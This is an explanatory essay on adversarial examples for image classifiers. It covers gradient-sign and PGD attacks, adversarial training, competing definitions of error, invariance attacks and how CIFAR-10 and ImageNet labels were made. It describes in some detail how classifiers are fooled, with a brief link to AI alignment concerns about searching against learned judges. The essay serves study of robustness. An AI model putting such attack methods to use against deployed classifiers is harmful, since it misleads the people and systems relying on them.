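# Can an image classifier be harder to fool than people? Arguments, and the limit set by human labels

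## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all are now neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make such networks mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, a name that now covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

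People mostly still see the cat in these pictures. Could a classifier ever be harder to fool than people are? The question is odder than it seems, because people also supply the labels used to judge whether a classifier is right.

### Labels and training

Nobody knows how to write down rules for recognising a cat, so the builders of a classifier instead collect a labelled data set, in which each picture is paired with the label that counts as correct, called its ground truth. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the ground truth. The training program computes the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the step on more pictures. Afterwards the builders test the network on pictures that weren't used in training, and the share it gets right is its clean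 accuracy.

Much of the research on adversarial examples uses a small data set, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is the harder and more realistic standard. The version in general use, ImageNet-1k, has a thousand classes, and networks commonly process its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

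### The size of a change

A computer stores a CIFAR-10 picture as 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, which makes the smallest possible step 1/255. A perturbation is a change added to these values. Experimenters who study small perturbations need a rule for what counts as small, and the two common rules are norms, which combine thousands of little changes into one number.

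The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 networks built to withstand attack. Its budgets are the usual ones: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in the l-infinity norm, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm.

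A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of a pixel's three colour values by up to eight steps out of 255, about 3 per cent of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every value in the picture this way at once. With an l2 budget, the attacker can spread the change out or concentrate it. A budget of 0.5 can move every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by a little over two steps, or a single value halfway from black to full brightness. Distances in the l2 norm also grow with the number of pixels. Two ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 typically lie about 130 apart, according to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, so a budget that would be enormous for CIFAR-10 can be modest for ImageNet.

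Without a limit on how much the attacker may change a picture, the test would be meaningless, because a large enough perturbation turns any picture into any other. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every picture into the same flat grey. Neither a classifier nor a person could then recover the right label.

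### How an attack works

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation, in the l2 norm, that makes a network return a chosen wrong label. For every network and picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random changes do far less damage. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Designed perturbations of roughly a sixteenth of that strength brought accuracy to zero.

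*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why the direction of a change to an image matters so much more than its size. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of the image's 3,072 values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights average 0.1 in size. Moving one value by 8/255 shifts the sum by about 0.003, a negligible amount. But if the attacker raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative, the small shifts add up to nearly 10. Random noise is not aligned with the weights in this way, so its contributions largely cancel.

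The same reasoning yields a very cheap attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, where training computes it with respect to the weights, and then moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the picture, y its ground-truth label, θ the weights and L the loss. One such step changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet network of the time, gave to a photograph, though the step altered each pixel by no more than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

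A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly moves a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls any value outside the budget back to its edge.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues turned the defender's task into a single mathematical problem, which most later work has adopted:

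$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a given picture x with ground truth y, the attacker picks the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over all the labelled pictures the network might be given. The defender then chooses the weights θ that minimize this average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every picture, no allowed perturbation would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

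Adversarial training tries to solve this problem in practice. At each step of training, the program alters pictures to fool the current network, usually with a few rounds of PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. A network trained this way is called robust, though it is less robust than the name suggests. The method takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rounds of attack for every training step and estimates that such a step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

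The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step attack at a large perturbation budget learned to cope with that attack but had no resistance to PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of pictures, and the losses it reached were tightly bunched. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that gradient-based attacks can do, though they acknowledge that it does not rule out isolated perturbations that do far more damage.

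In the formula, the picture changes from x to x + δ, but the label y stays the same, and nobody relabels the attacked picture. Goodfellow and colleagues, who had tried an early form of adversarial training, acknowledged that the procedure replaces a human labeller with a rule of thumb that copies the label from a nearby point. The rule is surely right for tiny perturbations, but only people looking at the pictures can determine whether it still holds at 8/255.

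### Robust accuracy and kinds of attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the perturbation budget. A weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find, so any measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the system, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an adversarial example on one system and tries it on another. This can work because different networks share some weaknesses. When Szegedy and colleagues designed perturbations on one small digit classifier and tried them on others, error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair. The results of Mądry and colleagues for one robust network on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8/255,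 illustrate how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | Test pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer PGD, designed on a second robust copy of the network | 64.2% |
| Transfer PGD, designed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with the last of these attacks. This complicates comparisons with people, because nobody can compute gradients through a human visual system. Experimenters instead show people adversarial examples made to fool networks, which are transfer attacks, whereas they test networks with white-box attacks.

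### The puzzle

CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of thing, is close to a solved problem when the pictures are unaltered. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's survey classifies 99.5 per cent of them correctly. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, keeps a public list of networks tested with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its reference network with ordinary training falls from 94.78 per cent accuracy on clean pictures to 0.00 per cent under attack at 8/255. Adversarial training has recovered much of that accuracy, and the best listed network reaches 73.71 per cent. But after years of work and thousands of papers, more than a quarter of the test pictures are still open to attack.

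Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel finds that 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks score, on average, 12 percentage points below the best ordinary network on these images. Some of that gap is due to older or smaller designs, but the robust networks still average between 7 and 8 points below ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

People seem unaffected by adversarial examples, and some researchers think people have no comparable weakness. The tests partly assume this. Mądry and colleagues say they choose the set of allowed perturbations to capture which pictures look alike to a person, and they leave better notions of similarity to future research. A budget of 8/255 is therefore a guess about how much a picture can change and still look the same to a person. If the guess is good, a person would have avoided every failure within the budget, but if it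 is too generous, some of the pictures counted as failures would puzzle anybody.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, became interested in adversarial examples because the problem looks like a small version of their own. People can tell a cat from a dog but cannot state the rule they use, so they train a classifier on labelled examples. The classifier agrees with them on almost every image anyone happens to check, but fails when somebody searches for disagreement. Human values seem to be another rule that people cannot write down. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a learned function that judges actions correctly on ordinary inputs is not safe to use as the target of an enormous search for unusual ones.

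The essay also recounts a 2018 disagreement between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient training to leave odd errors that a powerful enough search would find, and he did not think more computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would work given a large enough network and enough data. The CIFAR-10 figures do not settle the disagreement, because robust accuracy has risen a long way since 2018, partly through scale, but is still far below clean accuracy.

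Both men were asking whether a machine could match the human rule. Whether it could do better than people is a different question, because people chose the labels it is scored against. A CIFAR-10 picture counts as a horse because somebody judged that it shows a horse. People also decided what each class includes, and Krizhevsky notes that pickup trucks belong to neither "automobile" nor "truck". A network can score higher on these labels than a tired or careless person. But when its answer differs from the label, the answer is counted as wrong, and nothing in the test could show that it was right.

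## What it means to fool a classifier or a person

An attacker fools a classifier by altering a photograph so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers have used at least three definitions of a wrong answer, often without saying which. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each one compares the classifier's answer with. Whether a classifier can be harder to fool than people depends on the definition.

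### Three kinds of error

The classifier f gives picture x the label f(x), and c(x) is the correct label, whatever makes a label correct. The attacked picture is x + δ, as before.

- Changed prediction, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x): the answer differs from the one the classifier gave before the attack. It makes no difference whether either answer was right.
- Fixed-label error, f(x + δ) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the correct label of the original picture.
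- True-label error, f(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ): the answer differs from the correct label of the altered picture, the one the classifier actually received.

The training formula of Mądry and colleagues uses fixed-label error, and so does robust accuracy as researchers normally report it.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original picture and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. They call the second condition truth proximity. Both conditions are usually safe to assume when nobody can see the perturbation, so the choice of definition matters mainly when the budget is large enough for a picture to change class.

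*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label is whether the number of ones is odd or even, so changing any single digit changes the correct label. Suppose a classifier labels every string correctly. If an attacker may change one digit, this classifier makes a fixed-label error on every string, because it gives the correct label for the changed string but is scored against the label of the original. Its true-label error is zero. Both groups of researchers prefer true-label error because a scoring rule that marks a perfect classifier wrong on every input is hard to defend.

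A classifier can also look stable and still be easy to fool. Suppose the correct rule is to accept a checklist if two particular boxes are ticked, but a classifier has learned a rule that requires those two boxes and eighteen others. It rejects nearly every random checklist. The formulas that Diochnos and colleagues derive for rules of this kind show that an attacker must change about ten boxes on average to change the classifier's answer, so it looks very stable. But the correct answer depends on only two boxes, and an attacker needs at most three changes on average to produce a checklist that the classifier gets wrong.

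Almost everyone still counts fixed-label errors because the label of the original picture is already in the data set. Measuring true-label error requires the correct label of every altered picture the attacker could produce. For one CIFAR-10 picture at a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, so the number of possible pictures has about 3,780 digits. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls true-label error typically unmeasurable because altered inputs lack labels, and uses fixed-label error instead. That is a little too pessimistic, since experimenters can pay people to label the altered pictures that an attack finds, which reveals at least some of the true-label errors.

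Another solution is to include the true label in the definition of an adversarial example. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) counts an altered picture as adversarial only if its true label has not changed. This definition is neat, but a person still has to look at the picture to check the label.

### A horse that people see as a dog

The website *Human Perception Robustness Quiz* shows a photograph of a horse, a faint perturbation, and the sum of the two. According to its captions, both people and neural networks see a horse in the original and a dog in the sum. Bartoldson and colleagues found such images in their work on CIFAR-10.

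Suppose that everyone who looks at the altered picture, with as much time as they like, agrees that it shows a dog. Two classifiers correctly labelled the original "horse", but one now answers "dog" while the other still answers "horse". Their scores depend on the definition, and for true-label error they also depend on what makes a label correct. A perception-based label has to match what people see in the image, while a fact-based label has to match something outside the viewer's judgement, here a record of which animal was in front of the camera.

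| | Classifier that answers "horse" | Classifier that answers "dog" | People, who see a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-label error (correct label: horse) | No | Yes | Yes |
| True-label error, perception-based (correct label: dog) | Yes | No | No |
| True-label error, fact-based (correct label: horse) | No | Yes | Yes |

The column for people explains most of the confusion about whether a machine could beat them. If c is human judgement, then for people f and c are the same function, so f(x + δ) always equals c(x + δ) and people have zero true-label error at every budget. A classifier can tie with them by always agreeing, but it can't win, because every disagreement counts as the classifier's error. People get a perfect score because their judgement defines the correct labels, so the score doesn't measure how good their eyesight is.

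However, only the person or group whose judgement defines c is guaranteed a zero. If c is the majority view of forty viewers, a classifier can still do better than any one of them.

Under fixed-label error, people can be fooled, and a classifier can outperform them. If an attacker alters an image labeled "horse" and people answer "dog", a classifier that still answers "horse" scores better than they do. This may not be a real advantage, because the score is the same whether the classifier recognized a horse that the attacker tried to disguise or missed a change that made the picture show a dog.

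The fact-based row of the table matches the fixed-label row because editing a picture does not change what stood in front of the camera. Therefore c(x + δ) equals c(x) for every perturbation. This is right for some tasks, such as diagnosis from medical scans, since doctoring a scan does not change whether the patient has a tumour. For pictures of animals, it can give absurd results. If an attacker replaced every pixel of the horse picture with the pixels of a dog photograph, the correct answer would still be "horse", because the original photograph was of a horse.

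### Mistakes and disagreements

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tests whether pictures altered to fool networks also mislead people who see them for a fraction of a second. It defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and stresses that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgement. If it were, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition.

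Their example is deciding whether a number is prime, a task with an objective answer. Many people in a hurry would call 91 prime, but it is 7 times 13, and a useful classifier should label it composite whatever people think. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, a co-author of the study, takes the same position on pictures. He writes that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the ground truth in object recognition, but that human perception does not define the truth.

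An altered photograph has nothing like the factors of 91 to settle its true class. Elsayed and colleagues concede that the perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and they find it "philosophically difficult" to define the real class of an image that is not a picture of a real object. They therefore stipulate that an answer is wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and they assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class. They thus measure fixed-label error and rely on truth proximity to make it equal to true-label error.

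That assumption can be questioned because the main perturbations are large. They change pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget, and Elsayed and colleagues made them large enough to notice on the screen. To support the assumption, they report that the changes generally do not alter the class for a person with no time limit, and they invite readers to check this against the printed examples. One picture showed a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake, and they also surveyed 13 people who saw it for longer.

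This is a sensible check for the question they were asking. It takes an unhurried viewer's judgment as the standard, and a hurried viewer can be wrong by that standard. But they acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time will need a better source of ground truth than people looking at pictures.

Other results make it doubtful that changes of this size are safe in general. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) collects several from earlier work. A perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers, and changes of 32/255 can turn one class gradually into another. A random perturbation of 16/255, by contrast, is meaningless to a viewer. Whether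 a picture keeps its class therefore depends on the picture and the direction of the change, and no single value of ε can guarantee it.

Wrongly assuming that a picture's label still fits after an attack also does harm during adversarial training, which attaches the old label to the attacked picture. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that if the attack has damaged the content, the network is in effect learning from a wrongly labelled example. It offers this as a reason why training with large perturbations lowers accuracy on clean pictures so sharply.

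### When the picture changes and the answer does not

Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers that are too sensitive, so their answer changes even though the picture still shows a cat. Tramèr and colleagues study classifiers that are too invariant, which keep giving the old answer after an attacker makes a small change that turns the picture into something else. This looks like perfect resistance under fixed-label error but is a failure under true-label error.

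They argue that no choice of budget avoids both problems, as long as the norm measures similarity differently from people. In one of their ImageNet examples, a perturbation of size 19 in the l2 norm replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random perturbation of the same size is imperceptible. A network trained to ignore every change of that size must also ignore the pineapple, but one trained to ignore only smaller changes may still be fooled by meaningless noise.

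A better measure of distance would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to a given goldfinch than any picture of something else. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. Tramèr and colleagues use this to prove that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly.

They used MNIST, a data set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which networks had achieved strong robustness at large budgets. Their program took a digit, searched for the closest example of a different digit after slight rotations and shifts, and moved the first picture towards the second as far as the budget allowed. They made 100 such pictures for each type of attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

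Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the viewers agreed on a label that differed from the original. All the viewers agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. At a budget of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white, the program's attacks succeeded in 21 per cent of cases. At 0.4 their success rate was 37 per cent, and the rate for the handmade pictures was 88 per cent.

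Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful pictures to several networks and counted how often each network's label matched the new human label. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched 33 per cent of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained at that budget never matched. At 0.4, the ordinary network matched 51 per cent of the time. Binary-ABS, a robust design with a reported robust accuracy of 60 per cent at that budget, matched 8 per cent of the time. These percentages rest on a few dozen pictures at most, but every robust network they tested did worse on these pictures than the ordinary one. When they trained a series of networks at increasing budgets, agreement with the human labels fell as the training budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat.

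The most telling case is a network with a certified defence, meaning that its designers had proved that no perturbation within the budget could change certain answers. The proof guaranteed at least 87 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 of the program's pictures at that budget, successful or not, the network matched the original label 96 per cent of the time but the human viewers' label only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the handmade pictures it matched the viewers 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a low rate of fixed-label error, which is no longer desirable at a budget of 0.4.

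A person made those pictures specifically to change their class, so the 12 per cent doesn't estimate how the network would do on typical altered digits. A budget of 0.4 is also about 102 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps usual for CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that a network can be provably stable and still wrong, but not how often this happens at commonly used budgets.

Training can produce such a network without ruining its ordinary accuracy, which Tramèr and colleagues trace to the data. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so features that have little to do with a digit's shape can still predict its label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 within MNIST, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4. A network can rely on such clues and still pass every standard test. Training on digits that the attacker had also rotated and shifted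 made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. As of 2023, according to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, no method improved resistance to this kind of attack while keeping resistance to the usual kind.

### Pictures that nobody can recognise

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, shows invariance to much larger changes. His attack sets a minimum size for the perturbation, where other attacks set a maximum, and adjusts the pixels so that the network keeps its original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10 he went up to an l2 distance of 16, which is 32 times the usual limit. The network kept its answer every time, with confidence near 100 per cent, on pictures that had turned into coloured noise.

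He ran a small pilot in which five people gave 260 judgements with no time limit. For each image, they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or pressed a button marked "Cannot tell".

| Distance from the original (l2) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gives the original label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People give the original label | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
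| People answer "Cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| People give the original label, random noise of equal size | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

The pilot is tiny, with only 12 judgements behind the figures for the attack at a distance of 16, but the fall in human recognition from 85 to 8 per cent is large. The attack simply obscured the picture. Random noise of the same size did about as much harm, so the pilot provides no evidence that the attack found any special weakness in people.

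The attack preserved the network's answer at every step, so it never tried to fool the network. The network's score under fixed-label error, 100 per cent against 8 for people, is therefore not good evidence that it is superhuman. When Borji gave the most heavily altered pictures to a second network of a different design, it returned the original label for 48.5 per cent of them. Some trace of the original class evidently survives, but much of what the first network responds to is specific to that network.

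These pictures also differ from the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, who excluded anything that people could not label. When a 3 is changed into a 5, the correct answer becomes 5. For most of Borji's pictures, the sensible answer is that they show nothing recognisable. Participants had a button for that answer, but the network had to name one of ten classes.

Adversarial training didn't protect against this attack. A network with 45 per cent robust accuracy against ordinary PGD kept its label on these pictures as reliably as an undefended one. Borji concludes that resistance to small perturbations and resistance to his attack are unrelated. His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost every network he tested failed completely, which left hardly any variation to correlate.

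Taken to the limit, the demand for stability favours a classifier that ignores its input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that if the attacker may change the input in any way at all, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything has the lowest possible fixed-label error, whereas the correct function has the lowest true-label error. For example, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures are horses, and no attack can change the answer of a program that always says "horse", so its robust accuracy is 10 per cent at every budget. The ordinary reference network of Croce and colleagues scored zero at 8/255, which is worse than that program on this measure.

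## How images get the labels that count as true

Grading an image classifier requires a set of labelled images to compare its answers against. The people who build this set choose where to look for pictures, what to ask the labellers and what to throw away, and each choice affects which answers count as correct.

### How CIFAR-10 got its labels

The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from a larger collection called Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University spent six months searching the web for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each word, dropped exact duplicates and pictures that were mostly white, and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels. This left 80 million pictures, each labeled with the search term that had found it. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny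 Images*, calls these labels extremely unreliable.

Krizhevsky's team therefore paid students to clean up a small part of the collection. Each student took one class, such as "ship", and went through all the pictures the search engines had returned for that word and for narrower terms such as "frigate" and "ocean liner". The students only had to keep or reject each picture, not name what it showed.

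The students' instruction sheet gave one main test, which was whether they would be quite likely to say the class name if asked for a single basic category for the main object. They had to reject a picture with two equally prominent objects, even if both were ships. They also rejected line drawings and cartoons, but could keep fairly photorealistic drawings. They could also keep an object that was partly hidden or seen from an odd angle, provided they might have chosen the right label "without priming". This is hard to judge after an hour of looking for a single class, such as frogs.

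For CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's team checked every label that the students submitted instead of settling labels by vote. The team also removed near-duplicates and ended up with 6,000 pictures per class. The students' instructions were that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out, so they tended to leave out doubtful pictures. Pictures had to be clear to a human viewer to be included, which gives people an advantage on this test even before an attacker alters any pictures.

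### How ImageNet got its labels

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 noun concepts with 500 to 1,000 clean, full-resolution pictures each. Researchers generally use a selection of 1,000 of these concepts as classes. No class includes another, but many are similar, and 120 are dog breeds.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they collected images by sending each class name and its synonyms to several search engines. For "whippet", a slender breed of dog, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and repeated the searches in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. As with CIFAR-10, every picture came with a proposed label.

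Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, then checked the proposals. A worker saw a set of pictures for one class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

The team accepted a picture only if a convincing majority of workers voted for it, and the majority required depended on the class. Most people can recognise a cat, so a few votes are enough, but a reliable answer on a Burmese cat might take five. To set the requirement for each class, the team had at least ten workers vote on a sample of its pictures. They used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to show the class, given the votes it had received. They then collected votes on each remaining picture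 until this estimate was high enough.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found only five wrong labels. The workers were asked whether a picture contained the named object, and the labels were almost always correct in that sense. The check didn't test whether a person who saw the picture without the label would have given the same name.

### The wording of the question

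In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how much the wording matters. They took 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, and collected about 14 possible labels for each picture from its original label and the top five guesses of ten networks. Workers first judged each label separately, answering the original question of whether the picture contained it. New workers then saw the few labels with the most support side by side, chose one for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one.

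When asked the original question, workers accepted almost any plausible label. For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, some other label got at least as many votes as the official one. Workers often accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw a single object, but picked far fewer when they had to choose between labels. The original question is mildly leading, and a worker who has never heard of the other 23 terrier breeds in ImageNet has little reason to reject the one offered.

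The workers were also asked to choose the main object in each picture. Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from two or more classes, and in 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label. A photograph of a soldier might be labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, when most people would mention the uniform first. Across all the pictures, the workers' choice matched the official label only about 80 per cent of the time, though that label was among the options. Little of this disagreement is due to carelessness, since the official labels were produced by asking a different question.

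Later projects tried other wordings. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers normally use to compare networks. Five people looked at each picture sent for rating, along with up to eight candidate labels. They answered "yes" or "no" to a label if they were 95 per cent sure and "maybe" otherwise. Only 24,889 pictures went to human raters, because the team kept the original label wherever all its networks agreed with it. This saved a lot of money, but nobody would have caught a mistake that all the networks had learned from the original labels.

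*VisAlign* (2023), a data set for comparing networks with people, has ten classes (nine kinds of animal and "human") and an eleventh answer for anything else, including cases where the worker isn't sure. In the instructions' example, workers should choose "tiger" for a clear picture of a tiger, but the eleventh answer for a bag with a tiger pattern or a picture that shows only part of a tiger. A photograph of a tiger's hindquarters could therefore be labeled "tiger" under ImageNet's rules but count as uncertain under *VisAlign*'s.

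| Labelling project | What the labeller decides | What a doubtful labeller does |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky) | Would I name this class if asked for the main object? | Leans towards rejecting the picture |
| ImageNet (Russakovsky and colleagues) | Does the picture contain this object? | Votes yes or no, and the majority decides |
| Choice between labels (Tsipras and colleagues) | Which label fits each object, and which object is the main one? | Picks the likeliest label |
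| *Are we done with ImageNet?* | Is each of these labels present? | Answers "maybe" |
| *VisAlign* | Which of these ten classes is it? | Chooses the "uncertain" answer |

### Perception-based and fact-based labels

In all these procedures, people look at a picture, but the procedures do not specify what makes a label correct. A label is perception-based if it has to match what people see, and fact-based if it has to match something outside their judgement.

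One way to tell the two kinds of label apart is to imagine that every competent viewer studies the picture for as long as they like and they all agree. If they could still be wrong, the label is fact-based. It doesn't matter who writes the label down, since people record nearly all facts.

If a wax apple looks real enough in a photograph to fool everybody, the perception-based label is "apple" and the fact-based label is "wax ornament". CIFAR-10's main test would favour "apple", because that is what a viewer would say. The literal answer to ImageNet's question is no, but the workers would say yes because they see only the photograph. ImageNet's labels therefore record what workers perceive, even though the question is about what the object is. This usually does no harm, since most things that look like apples are apples.

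A drawing of a dog is harder to label than a photograph, because there may never have been a dog. The best candidate for a fact is what the artist meant to draw. If a child says the picture is a dog and everyone else sees a cow, the label based on what the child meant differs from the label based on what people see. CIFAR-10 mostly avoids this problem by excluding line drawings. Its companion dataset, CIFAR-100, can't avoid it entirely, because one of its hundred classes is "dinosaur". Nobody has photographed a living dinosaur, so those labels must be based on what models, skeletons and artists' pictures look like.

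A photographer may know that the grey smear in a badly blurred photograph is her cat, even if no one else can make it out. The fact-based label is then "cat", but the perception-based label is "cannot tell". Many CIFAR-10 pictures are mild versions of this case. The dataset's makers shrank them from larger originals, so someone who had seen the original might know what a picture shows even when the small version is unclear.

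A picture from an image generator has no subject that stood in front of a camera. The prompt is recorded, but a prompt for a horse can produce something that everybody takes for a dog, and it would be odd to insist that they are all mistaken. The perception-based label therefore seems to be the only reasonable one. Elsayed and colleagues had much the same problem labeling their altered photographs.

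A biopsied skin lesion is the clearest case of a fact-based label. If the tissue is cancerous, dermatologists who all judge the lesion harmless from a photograph are wrong. But the biopsy result is also a human judgement, made by a pathologist who examines the tissue under a microscope and sometimes makes mistakes. The label is fact-based because it rests on better evidence than the photograph contains, which is also why a machine could in principle predict it from the photograph more accurately than people can.

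Some ImageNet labels, like "cat", are close to perception-based, but the label for a rare terrier may record a fact that most viewers couldn't see. Tsipras and colleagues point out that when workers accept several similar breeds for the same dog, their votes can't determine the label, so it comes from the search engine. The search result presumably depends on text near the picture on the web, perhaps written by the dog's owner, who knows the breed. They found that networks could tell some pairs of classes apart even though workers kept accepting both labels, most likely because the search results for those pairs were mostly accurate. On other pairs, no network did much better than chance, probably because the searches had mixed up the pictures.

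### When labellers disagree

Labellers disagree for several reasons. Some are careless or ignore the instructions. Others know more than their colleagues, or draw the line between two classes in a different place. Sometimes the picture doesn't contain enough information. A majority vote discards the disagreement whatever its cause, so a picture that 26 out of 50 people called "cat" gets the same label as one that all 50 did.

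Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept the disagreement between labellers. Their data set, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with 47 to 63 judgements per picture and an average of 51. The 2,571 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each classified 200 pictures, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. They were told to be quick and accurate but had no time limit. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and Peterson and colleagues removed 14 people who got too many of these wrong.

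People mostly agreed on the labels, and most of the uncertainty was in about 30 per cent of the pictures. That is still a lot for a data set whose makers had tried to keep only clear pictures, but the task was also different. Krizhevsky's students had checked whether a picture found by searching for "deer" showed a deer, while these participants had to choose among ten classes with no suggested label.

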